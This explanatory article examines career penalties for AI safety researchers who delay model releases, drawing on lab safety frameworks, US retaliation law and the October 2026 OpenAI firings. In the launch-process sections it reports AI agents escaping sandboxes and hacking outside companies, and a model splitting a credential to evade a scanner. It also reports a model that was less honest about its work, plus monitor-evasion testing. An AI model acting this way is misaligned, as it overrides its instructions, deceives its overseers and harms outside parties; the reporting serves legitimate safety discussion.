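# Career penalties for AI researchers who delay releases for safety, and what they mean for safety culture

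## How an AI model reaches release, and where safety work can delay it

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta. Every frontier lab employs people who check whether a new model is dangerous or unreliable before customers get it, and they occasionally ask for more time. Some of them have later lost their job, their team or their say in decisions, though they and their employers often disagree about whether caution was the reason. A loss that does result from such caution is a career penalty. These penalties may damage a lab's safety culture, the shared habits and priorities that shape how an organisation treats risk when safety competes with other goals.

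OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides the process of building and releasing a model into research, internal deployment (use by the company's own staff) and external deployment (use by everyone else). A finer division would be training, internal use, testing, fixes, sign-off and launch. These stages overlap a good deal, since testers work on half-finished versions while training continues, and a model with a bad test result goes back to an earlier stage.

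### What a safety framework is

A lab's safety framework links these steps. It is a published policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities the lab tests for and what it must do when a model reaches them. Anthropic released its first in September 2023. METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, compared several developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It found that they share conditions for halting deployment and development, and a timetable for evaluations.

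OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two risk thresholds in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves AI. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before releasing the model, which can delay the launch. A model reaches the "Critical" threshold if it creates a new kind of threat. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to sell the model, so training can be delayed too.

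It is unclear how firmly these policies bind developers. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research institute GovAI, Anthropic promised in the first version of its framework to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. The paper adds that such frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one careful developer stops and the others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace. The policy also concedes that safety goals can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

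### One model from training to launch

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, is a useful example because the company wrote about the delays as they happened. Nearly all of this account comes from OpenAI, and outsiders cannot check most of the figures.

A large model first learns from a huge quantity of text and then goes through reinforcement learning (RL), in which it attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. During RL the model often runs code and uses software tools, so it can do damage before any customer uses it. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

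OpenAI then stopped RL training for two weeks on the models it meant to deploy, including part of Astra's. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), engineers reviewed the research workloads individually to decide which could safely resume, and many were still paused in mid-August. The company kept some larger runs for later versions of Astra on hold longer, and restarted the main one on 28 August.

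Missing monitoring can therefore cause delays at this stage. Under OpenAI's new arrangement, automated detectors monitor the model's activity and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. The most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams, who have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they cannot, they should pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models, so it competes with research for computing power even when nothing goes wrong. Paperwork may soon cause delays too. OpenAI argues in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation should be a condition of continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

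Next, the lab's own staff start using the model. The best account of what can go wrong here is OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which describes another of the company's models, built to work alone for very long periods. Users told it to post some results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but it spent an hour finding a hole in the sandbox (the sealed environment meant to contain it) and published them on GitHub, a public code site. It also split a login credential in two so that a security scanner would not recognise it. The existing tests had caught none of this. OpenAI paused access and restored it, with limits, only after turning the failures into new tests, retraining the model to keep track of its instructions over long sessions and building a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that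 the company went further with Astra and required an alignment evaluation (a test of whether the model behaves as intended) before internal use.

Formal testing covers both what the model can do and what it tends to do. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, the testers built a fresh set from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Experts also set Astra against a hardened browser and operating system, and it broke into both. OpenAI had judged on 7 August that Astra might be Critical. It took more than three weeks to settle the question, announcing on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), that the model did meet the Critical threshold.

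An unfinished evaluation is an ordinary reason for delay. Anthropic once completed a round of tests three days after its deadline because the teams wanted to draw out the model's full abilities. It then lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six, saying it wanted to avoid rushed, lower-quality work (Anthropic, 2026).

Outside testers have much less time to spare. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some say they now get days where they used to get weeks. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects the published figures, but the list needs some caution because miclchen used an AI model for the research and checked only part of it by hand. METR had seven days with a version of GPT-4.5 in early 2025 and three weeks with GPT-5 that summer. In early 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute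 had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research, another outside tester, gave no formal assessment of that model because designing the experiments would have taken too long. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most such evaluations. A lab that followed the code exactly, and could not do other work during the evaluation, would add about four weeks to its schedule.

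The lab then stabilises the model, which means finding and correcting unsafe or unreliable behaviour and adding monitoring and safeguards before releasing the model or using it more widely. Some of this work, such as adding classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers for misuse), leaves the model unchanged. Other faults need retraining, which causes longer delays because the changed model may no longer match its old test results and has to be tested again.

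According to OpenAI's figures, retraining greatly improved Astra's results on safety tests. Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests in jailbreak tests (attempts to trick a model past its restrictions), compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulated hacking exercise with a forbidden shortcut, Sol tried to take the shortcut in 56% of tests and Astra never did, though OpenAI ran that comparison without the safeguards that apply in normal use.

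Such improvements may not last. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported for the Wall Street Journal that the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, was worse at being honest about what it had or hadn't done and at asking permission before going ahead with tasks. OpenAI's own researchers raised the concerns during internal testing, and the company dropped the release to work on later models.

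The release then needs approval. At OpenAI, a committee of senior staff makes a recommendation and the company's leadership decides. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve the release. A company can also release a model only partially. OpenAI at first restricted Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, so a safety objection may be about how widely to release a model as much as whether to release it.

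A lab can apparently skip steps. A forum post, *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, alleges that OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026 without a system card, the document in which a lab reports a model's test results. As far as its writers know, the model was also released without any safety evaluations. A missing system card is weak evidence that a lab ran no tests, but without one, outsiders can't tell whether it did.

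### Where launch dates come from

Labs do not publish how they choose a launch date, but the most obvious pressure on it is competition from other labs. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a 2026 petition, "Pacing the Frontier", which asks the US government to back an international way of slowing development. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the signatories accept that no lab can slow down by itself because of "intense competitive pressure". The article also mentions the fear of losing the lead to China, and estimates that roughly 40% of the stock market now depends on expectations about AI.

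Release dates also depend on customers and events. The day before its annual developer conference, where chief executive Sam Altman was due to give the keynote, OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

Investors are a newer source of pressure at Anthropic, which went public on 19 November 2026 after raising $81 billion. Eleven days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of six weeks or more. News reports differ on what he delayed. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) describes a delay to training, while *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a delay to public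 release, along with limits on use by employees. Amodei said he was holding back the release because the misuse classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models.

A six-week delay, trivial in most industries, matters in AI because new models follow each other so quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra at the start of September and had planned its successor for October, so a six-week delay can use up the whole interval between one flagship model and the next. A model that would have led the market on its original date may be second by the time it comes out. The lab also keeps paying for its chips and data centres, whether they are training the new model or sitting idle while engineers finish an isolation system. Faster releases also leave less time for testing. OpenAI gave its quicker pace of deployment as a reason for moving towards evaluations that it can run at scale, with deeper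 checks only periodically.

Caution may also have some commercial value. Amodei warns in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but he thinks there is also a pull in the other direction. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that rival companies became interested in the practice after those recruits told them why. He adds that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Amodei is hardly a neutral source on this. Companies also announce the delays they agreed to but not the requests that managers turned down, so the public record probably makes labs look more patient than they are.

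### Who does the safety work, and what they depend on

"Safety staff" covers several jobs. Safety researchers study how models behave, design evaluations, try to break safeguards and develop training methods to make models more reliable. Security staff protect the company's systems and its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from thieves, insiders and, increasingly, the models themselves. Policy staff write the rules for what customers may do, help draft the safety framework and deal with governments. Product engineers build the services people use, such as ChatGPT, and are usually under the most direct pressure to meet a launch date. These roles overlap, so a product engineer may be the first to notice a dangerous fault, and someone with "safety" in their title may spend most of the week making a launch possible.

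Researchers at a frontier lab are employed on broadly similar terms. They typically get a salary and a grant of equity (shares or a claim on shares), which usually becomes theirs in instalments over several years. The equity's value rises and falls with the company's. Staff at a private company can generally sell only when the company allows it, while a listed company's shares have a daily price. Either way, both the researcher who asks for a delay and the colleagues who have to wait have a financial stake in the outcome.

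Managers also review each person's work, often once or twice a year and often with comments from colleagues. These reviews commonly affect bonuses, further equity and promotion. Whether they give proper credit for preventing harm is a separate question.

People outside the field are less familiar with how much researchers depend on their employer for the means to do their work. Experiments on large models need a great deal of computing power, which the company rations between teams. They also need access to the models, which labs restrict for good security reasons. In 2024 Anthropic described plans for detailed, role-by-role permissions governing which sensitive assets each employee could reach. Under a system like that, a change of role can end a research project even if the researcher's pay stays the same.

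Most engineers could leave and write good software elsewhere, but a safety researcher studying whether an unreleased model conceals its reasoning needs that particular model, preferably with its safeguards off and its internal activity open to inspection. *The Checklist*, an essay on what AI safety work will involve, argues more generally that this work depends largely on access to frontier technology.

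Outside testers' limited access gives a fair idea of what a researcher loses by leaving an AI company. These testers often share a single connection to the model, which cuts them off once they reach a usage cap. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that because companies give this access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". Anthropic has since brought several outside evaluators into the company with what it calls "employee-like access". Dependence on the company can also work in researchers' favour when management wants it to. When OpenAI moved its paused workloads to more secure systems in August 2026, it prioritised safety and alignment work.

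## What counts as a career penalty

Someone suffers a career penalty when they lose a job, pay, standing, resources or prospects because they did something for the sake of safety, such as objecting to a release, reporting a bad test result or asking for a delay. The act and the loss are usually easy to check, so most disputes are about whether the act caused the loss.

An evaluator performs a safety act just by writing up a failed test in the usual way, because the result may delay a launch whether or not the evaluator wants it to. Refusing to do something can also count, as when a researcher won't sign a misleading test report. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US laws against workplace discrimination, similarly says in its guidance on retaliation that an employee can oppose a practice by "standing pat", for instance by refusing an order to fire a junior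 colleague for discriminatory reasons.

### Forms of loss

These run roughly from the most visible to the least:

- Dismissal. Everyone can see that it happened, though not always why.
- Forced exit, where the employer makes the job so unpleasant that the person resigns. US employment lawyers call this constructive discharge. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, also investigates whistleblower complaints, and its manual sets a high bar here. The employer must have created the conditions deliberately, in response to the complaint, and they must be bad enough that a reasonable person would have felt compelled to leave.
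- Lost equity. People who leave usually forfeit the shares that are not yet theirs, so the date of a dismissal can matter a great deal. A smaller grant at the next review also costs money, but only the researcher and a few managers will know about it.
- Removal from a project. The researcher keeps the same title and salary but no longer works on the model that worried them.
- Withdrawn computing power or access to models. Labs ration both anyway, so a manager can cut someone's share without having to explain it.
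- Missed promotion. Plenty of good people miss out in any given year, so one refusal proves little.
- Exclusion from meetings. Outsiders never hear of this, and the researcher may not find out until after the decision.

Some of these losses are too small to matter, and US law has a reasonable test for which ones count. OSHA considers an action adverse if it could dissuade a reasonable employee from raising a concern. In an EEOC example, a supervisor who takes a few colleagues to lunch and leaves out the one who complained is being petty, but probably isn't breaking the law. Excluding only that employee from the whole unit's regular weekly lunch might be unlawful. The Supreme Court held in 2006 that a transfer to harder, dirtier work was serious enough even though the pay grade stayed the same. A lower court decided that a temporary move from an office to a cubicle was not.

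The same reasoning works for a lab. Losing a week of computing time or missing one planning meeting is a minor setback. Losing access to the model a project depends on is serious, and so is losing a permanent place in the meeting that approves releases, which may be a researcher's only chance to influence them. The test also doesn't depend on how brave the person is, so someone who keeps objecting after a demotion has still been penalized.

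### What is not a career penalty

Being overruled is the event most often confused with a career penalty. If a lab listens to a researcher's objection and releases the model anyway, it may have made a serious mistake, but it hasn't penalized the researcher. The career penalty begins if the lab then treats the researcher worse, for example by giving the next evaluation to someone more agreeable.

A researcher who resigns in protest can lose a great deal of money and access, but resigning was the researcher's choice. What happens afterwards needs separate treatment, as the U.S. Supreme Court's *University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center v. Nassar* (2013) illustrates. Naiel Nassar, a doctor, resigned from a university post and blamed harassment by a superior. An appeals court found too little evidence that the university had forced him out. But he had also lined up a job at an affiliated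 hospital, which withdrew its offer after the superior's boss, upset by the resignation letter, protested. The boss said a contract required the hospital's doctors to be members of the university's faculty. Nassar's retaliation claim rested on the blocked job, not the resignation.

Reorganisations are harder to judge. Companies close and merge teams for many reasons, and safety staff lose jobs along with everyone else. But a manager who already wants to be rid of a researcher may use a round of cuts to do it, so a genuine reorganisation may still include someone who was chosen because of a safety objection.

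Raising a concern doesn't protect anyone from discipline for real misconduct, such as threatening a colleague or falsifying results. But the employer must have acted because of that misconduct. If managers had known about it for a year and minded only after the employee raised the concern, it may not be the reason for the discipline.

### How courts test the causal link

Employment law protects only some kinds of concern, and how far it covers AI staff is a separate question. But courts have debated causation in retaliation disputes for decades, and their methods are useful even where the law doesn't apply. OSHA's *Elements of a Whistleblower Complaint* (2025) lists four elements shared by all 25 statutes under which the agency investigates complaints: the employee did something the law protects, the employer knew or suspected it, the employer took an adverse action, and the protected activity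 and the adverse action were connected.

The knowledge element rules out coincidences, since a manager can't punish an objection that nobody has heard of. Suspicion is enough, though. OSHA's manual gives the example of a complaint about the only lathe in a plant, which points to the only lathe operator. An anonymous report about an evaluation that two people ran would similarly cast suspicion on both of them. The person who makes the final decision may also not know about the objection and simply accept a recommendation from a supervisor who resents it. In that case OSHA attributes the supervisor's knowledge and motive to the decision-maker, which lawyers call the "cat's paw" theory.

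Statutes differ on how strong the connection must be. The stricter standard, "but-for" causation, requires the employee to show that the loss would not have happened without the protected act. The U.S. Supreme Court applied this standard to Nassar's claim by five votes to four, partly because it feared that an easier test would encourage frivolous lawsuits. The protected act doesn't have to be the only cause of the loss, or even the main one. The EEOC illustrates this with an example from a criminal case, in which poison given to a man already weakened by several diseases is a but-for cause of his death if he would have lived without it. Making a loss happen sooner can also count. One appeals court allowed a claim from a worker whose employer had fired her earlier than planned because she complained.

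Under the "contributing factor" standard, the employee only has to show that the protected act played some part. The employer can then escape liability only with "clear and convincing" evidence that it would have done the same thing anyway, which OSHA explains as showing that this is highly probable or reasonably certain. Some environmental statutes use a middle standard, "motivating factor", under which the employee has to prove more and the employer less. Congress first adopted the contributing-factor standard in 1989 for government whistleblowers, and later extended it to industries such as aviation and finance where the public depends on people speaking up.

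The choice between the but-for and contributing-factor standards matters most when an employer has mixed motives. Suppose a lab dismisses a researcher who objected to a launch and had also missed several deadlines. A jury is sure that the objection counted against her, but thinks it about 60% likely that the lab would have dismissed her for the deadlines alone. She loses under the but-for standard, because she can't show that the lab would probably have kept her if she hadn't objected. She wins under the contributing-factor standard, because the lab must show it is highly probable that it would have dismissed her anyway, and 60% is well short of that.

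Both standards therefore depend on what would have happened without the objection. They differ mainly in who has to prove this and who loses when it is unclear. The but-for test seems right for defining a career penalty, since someone who would have lost the job anyway, on the same day and the same terms, did not lose it because of caution. But the researcher should not have to prove this every time, because the employer holds most of the records.

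### Murray v. UBS and the question of intent

In *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held that employees can prove retaliation under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act without showing that their employer acted with retaliatory intent. The Act protects employees who report suspected fraud at publicly traded companies.

Trevor Murray's job was a little like that of a safety evaluator. At UBS, a securities firm, he wrote research for clients on bonds backed by commercial mortgages, and regulations required him to certify that his reports were independent. He told his supervisor that two leaders of the trading desk were pressing him to skew them. The supervisor was sympathetic but warned him not to "alienate" the desk. Murray later complained that colleagues were leaving him out of meetings, and the supervisor told him to write what the business line wanted. The supervisor had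 recently given him a very strong review, but now recommended that UBS let him go or, failing that, move him to a job on the trading desk where he wouldn't have to certify reports. The desk didn't want him, and UBS fired him in February 2012.

UBS argued that market conditions and a $2 billion trading loss had forced it to cut jobs. The jury didn't accept that Murray would have lost his job in those cuts anyway, and recommended damages of nearly $1 million. The Second Circuit appeals court threw out the verdict because the trial judge had not told the jury that Murray had to prove "retaliatory intent".

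The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. It took retaliatory intent to mean something like ill will, and found no such requirement in the statute. An employer breaks the law if it treats someone worse because of protected whistleblowing, even if it believes the person would be happier in a different job. At a lab, this might be a manager who moves an anxious researcher off a launch team to spare them the stress. Justice Alito wrote in a concurrence that intent still matters in a narrower sense, because the whistleblowing must be one of the employer's reasons.

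UBS had warned that such a rule would punish innocent employers, such as one with no work left for a whistleblower whose disclosure drove away a client. The Court answered by changing one fact at a time. UBS has a defence if it would have cut the same job had the client left for another reason.

Murray still has no final judgment, because the Second Circuit threw out the verdict again in *Murray v. UBS Sec., LLC* (2025), this time over the definition of a contributing factor. The trial judge had told the jury that a contributing factor was anything that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to fire him. The majority held, with one judge dissenting, that whistleblowing must actually cause the dismissal or help to cause it. For example, a company might ask its lawyers about the risk of being sued before it fires a whistleblower. The whistleblowing would then have affected the process without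 necessarily contributing to the result.

Murray told the Supreme Court in the petition for *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2025) that eight other appeals courts use the broader definition. OSHA's 2022 manual for investigators also uses it. On 24 November 2025, the Court declined to hear the case (SCOTUSblog, *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC*, 2025), so the meaning of the standard still depends on where the employee sues.

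### The usual evidence

Employers rarely write down that they are firing someone for objecting, so most evidence of retaliation is circumstantial. The most familiar kind is timing. A dismissal a week after a complaint suggests retaliation more strongly than one two years later, although a long gap doesn't rule it out. The EEOC cites a doctor who was fired by a hospital five years after he sued it for age discrimination, and who won his case. One of the people who decided to fire him had threatened, years earlier, that he would never work there again if he sued.

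Timing is probably weaker evidence of a penalty for safety staff than for most employees. A tester whose job is to find faults may report one every few weeks, so almost anything bad that happens to them will come soon after a report. A sudden change in how managers treat the person is stronger evidence, such as a poor review after several good ones with no obvious change in the work.

Changing explanations also count against an employer. In one case the EEOC describes, a company first said it had dismissed a worker because of job cuts, then called the departure a mutual decision, and finally said the worker had broken a policy. Such changes can be innocent, for instance if the company discovered more facts later. Even a false reason doesn't prove retaliation, because an employer may lie to hide something merely embarrassing.

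The best evidence of retaliation is often how the employer treated colleagues who did the same thing. In an EEOC example, a saleswoman with an excellent record supports a colleague's harassment claim. Her shop then fires her for swapping a shift without 48 hours' notice, although staff commonly swapped shifts on the day. OSHA's investigators also ask what the employer did when it first learned of the alleged misconduct, and whether it followed its own disciplinary procedure. If the employee did nothing wrong, they ask whether the employer honestly believed otherwise, since an honest mistake is not retaliation.

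Comparisons like these are difficult at a frontier lab. A safety team may have only a handful of people, each doing different work, and perhaps nobody else has ever broken the same rule. Courts can order a company to produce emails and personnel files, but journalists and former colleagues usually have only two conflicting accounts, so people outside the company often can't resolve a disputed case.

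### Three hard cases

Imagine a researcher who discovers that a model can evade its monitoring. Her manager does nothing, so she sends unreleased test results to an outside evaluator without permission. She is right about the danger, and the lab fires her for breaking its confidentiality rules. (The facts of this invented case are clear, unlike those of OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, which Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, describes as a dispute over whether the reason was safety or the handling of sensitive information.)

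When a lab fires a researcher for leaking sensitive material over a safety concern, whether she suffered a career penalty depends on how the lab would have treated an employee who leaked equally sensitive material for an unrelated reason, such as impressing a prospective employer. If the lab would have fired that employee too, it punished the researcher for the leak. If it would have given only a warning, the difference between a warning and a dismissal is a career penalty, even though she broke the rule.

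This comparison has a weakness, however, because a lab could write a confidentiality rule so broad that nobody could report a serious danger without breaking it, and then enforce it consistently. OSHA faces a similar problem when employers discipline workers for reporting injuries late or in the wrong way. In its manual, OSHA accepts that employers need procedures but requires that they be reasonable and not unduly burden workers' ability to report. Investigators consider whether the breach was minor or extensive, whether the worker had a reasonable basis for it and whether the employer has a substantial interest in the rule. On that approach, much depends on whether the researcher had another way to get the danger looked at. The lab's case is much stronger if she ignored an independent safety board she could have gone to, but consistent enforcement isn't much of a defence if her manager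 was the only permitted channel.

The second researcher raises repeated alarms, all of which prove false. US retaliation law doesn't generally require a complaint to be correct. The EEOC asks whether the employee had a reasonable, good-faith belief, which is a sensible test for safety work too. Someone who asks for more testing whenever the chance of a serious fault is 10% will be wrong nine times out of ten, even if their estimates are perfect. A lab that marks them down for those false alarms is penalising the caution it presumably hired them for.

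However, the EEOC doesn't protect an employee who makes an overwhelming number of plainly baseless complaints, or who spends so long protesting that the rest of the job goes undone. A researcher who keeps repeating a claim after good tests have refuted it is doing poor work, and a lower rating for that isn't a career penalty. But the manager who judges the warnings may also have a launch to deliver. A fair reviewer would consider what the researcher knew when they gave each warning, and would judge a colleague's overconfident reassurances just as strictly.

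The third researcher has never had a bad review or an unkind word, but he has not been promoted in six years. He has often delayed launches, usually with good reason. OSHA lists failure to promote as an adverse action, so his case can count as a penalty, but there may be no single decision to examine. The Murray jury faced a similar problem when it asked during deliberations whether someone could contribute to a dismissal "inactively", as in "I'm not fighting for him". A promotion may depend on a senior person arguing for it, and those who stay silent don't have to explain why.

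The best place to start is the lab's own criteria for promotion. In an EEOC example, a company passes over a woman it regards as a troublemaker and says the successful candidate had a better degree. If the company has always valued experience most, and she has far more of it, the degree looks like an excuse. Similarly, if our researcher's record matches those of colleagues who were promoted, and the main difference is the launches he delayed, there is a fair case that his caution held him back. If his research was also weaker than theirs, it may be impossible to tell whether the delays hurt him.

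In another case, the promotion committee has never heard of his objections. It simply counts successful launches, and he has fewer because he kept finding problems. This isn't retaliation under the four-part test, because nobody on the committee knew about his safety acts. But he lost a promotion because of his safety work, so it is a career penalty.

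## The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company says they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. All three deny wrongdoing, and Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its corporate interests. This is the best-documented recent dispute of its kind, because the researchers answered the allegations in detail and reporters and members of Congress followed up. But OpenAI hasn't published the evidence from its investigation, so outsiders can't tell who is right.

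### What the three did at OpenAI

Much of their work concerned chain-of-thought monitorability. Current models usually write out their reasoning in words before they answer or act, and a person or a second program can read this "chain of thought" for signs that the model is about to do something it shouldn't. A model becomes less monitorable if it does more of its reasoning in a form people can't read, or if the written reasoning no longer matches what the model does. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter published on 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say they started a cross-industry position paper on monitorability before they joined OpenAI.

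Korbak, who had previously worked at Anthropic, co-wrote OpenAI's safety strategy and tried to find out why models of the Astra generation had become less monitorable. He was also the technical point of contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) names the three outside investigators. Two were METR staff, and the third was Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, who was working for METR under contract. They spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. Reports in October about why OpenAI fired the researchers also mentioned Greenblatt.

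Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, the outside tester. At OpenAI he worked on alignment evaluations and took part in the Hugging Face investigation. He also oversaw an effort to get several AI companies to commit to keeping their models monitorable, which would have been hard to do without talking to people outside OpenAI.

Wang, a former OpenAI intern, returned to the company in 2025 after leading a team at the UK's AI Security Institute. She co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough to train or use. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) describes her as a program manager on the safety team. The three researchers credit her with coining the term "pacing", which the "Pacing the Frontier" petition later popularized. According to their letter, 394 OpenAI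 employees signed the petition.

### OpenAI's reasons

The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October, writing that the three researchers had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement to the newspaper, which accused the three of breaking its rules on "accessing and handling" sensitive information. The Journal later added their names, citing anonymous sources. OpenAI did not say what information the three had mishandled or who had received it.

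On 9 October, the day after the researchers published their letter, OpenAI responded on X. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes the company as saying that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". Chan reported for the Associated Press that the company also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Fortune's Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations. It did not connect the firings with METR or the Hugging Face incident.

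OpenAI's explanation has changed little since the first day, which counts in its favour, but it is so general that later facts could hardly contradict it. A company can have good reasons for saying little about why it fired someone. It may not want to draw attention to the secret it is trying to protect, and detailed accusations against named people could lead to a lawsuit. Still, OpenAI has given one broad description for three people whose own accounts differ a great deal.

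### The researchers' answers

Each of the three posted a short explanation on X with a link to the letter. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR. OpenAI's head of safety called him into a meeting and told him the company no longer trusted him, and a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email.

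Balesni's account is less clear. Chan quotes his belief that OpenAI fired the three "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". This is Balesni's interpretation and may not reflect anything OpenAI told him. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), he has also said OpenAI dismissed him for "speaking too much to third-party safety organisations". This could be a reason his managers gave or his own summary of it.

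In the letter, the three respond to each allegation, starting with a leak to the press. On 1 September, the technology publication The Information reported on a technique behind Astra that reportedly improved the model's performance but made its reasoning harder for people to see. Korbak and colleagues write that they were not the source and don't know who was. They say they had no motive, because the article undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits to such designs. This is plausible, but someone worried about the design might equally have thought publicity would help. OpenAI's public statements accuse the three of mishandling information, not of talking to the press.

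They then defend their contacts with outside groups. They say that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was writing its internal policies while the work was going on. Korbak "made every effort" to follow those policies as they stood. Balesni discussed his work on monitorability with board members and top executives, and understood that senior people supported it. He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

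Wang gave the most specific answer. She said the company had given her access to an executive's email to help with recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked IT to remove it, but they didn't, and she couldn't log out of the account herself. The executive's messages appeared unmarked among her own in her inbox. She accidentally opened a sensitive one meant for the executive, told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove her access.

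The researchers also mention a rumour that someone had shared a memo written for the board. They say OpenAI never raised this with them, so they had no chance to respond to what they believe is a mistaken assumption.

The letter and OpenAI's statements contradict each other less directly than they seem to, and both could be right. Korbak and colleagues mostly appeal to norms, writing that they acted within "the working norms of the time", while OpenAI appeals to policies. In many workplaces, staff ignore a strict written rule every day with their managers' knowledge, especially in an emergency. If that happened here, the three may well have broken a rule, but so had colleagues who kept their jobs, and OpenAI would need to explain why it singled out these three. The company might reasonably say that it had to enforce its rules more strictly after a serious leak, but an employer would normally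 announce such a change before firing anyone under it.

### What the researchers asked for

The letter is addressed to three bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI: the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. It contains three recommendations.

The first is that OpenAI keep its promise to place outside safety auditors inside the company. On 12 September, Sam Altman publicly committed to giving independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their firing as an excuse to end its work with METR or greatly reduce auditors' access.

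Second, they want OpenAI to preserve monitorability. They argue that nobody yet knows how to develop or release models safely without being able to monitor them, and that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. They say companies should not go ahead with developments that reduce monitorability further as long as they depend on it for safety.

Last, they recommend that OpenAI publicly support open discussion between its safety researchers and outsiders. They also ask for clear instructions on how employees may work with external safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". A clear written rule would also make it much easier for the company to defend a future dismissal. It is not clear whether OpenAI has issued such instructions.

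There is some evidence on the first of these fears. On 22 October, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and a Redwood Research employee tried to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. OpenAI therefore hadn't cut off all cooperation with METR over its findings, though the exercise may have taken place before the dismissals.

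As of late November, METR's list of publications included no statement about the dismissals themselves. METR would be a valuable witness, since it presumably knows a good deal about what Korbak told it. But it probably has confidentiality obligations, and it depends on OpenAI's goodwill for access, so its silence isn't evidence for either side.

### The phones and the Signal messages

The Wall Street Journal published a fuller account of the investigation about three weeks after the firings, which Free Press Journal summarised on 23 October. OpenAI reportedly began the investigation because it treated the article about Astra as a possible leak of its internal designs and wanted to find the source. In September, the company's security team called Korbak, Balesni and Wang into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones. It then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging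 app.

OpenAI suspected the three of passing details of its model designs to Greenblatt, partly through Signal's disappearing messages, which delete automatically after a set time. It is uncertain who sent what. According to Free Press Journal, the security team found that "some of them" had been messaging an outside researcher. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, writes that the team found disappearing messages switched on in the researchers' chats with Greenblatt, but doesn't distinguish between the three. The researchers' letter, published two weeks before the Journal's report, doesn't mention Signal.

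This evidence is weaker than it may sound. Many people use disappearing messages for ordinary privacy, and the setting doesn't show that anyone sent confidential information. Greenblatt had worked inside OpenAI on the Hugging Face investigation, so Korbak, at least, had a good professional reason to talk to him.

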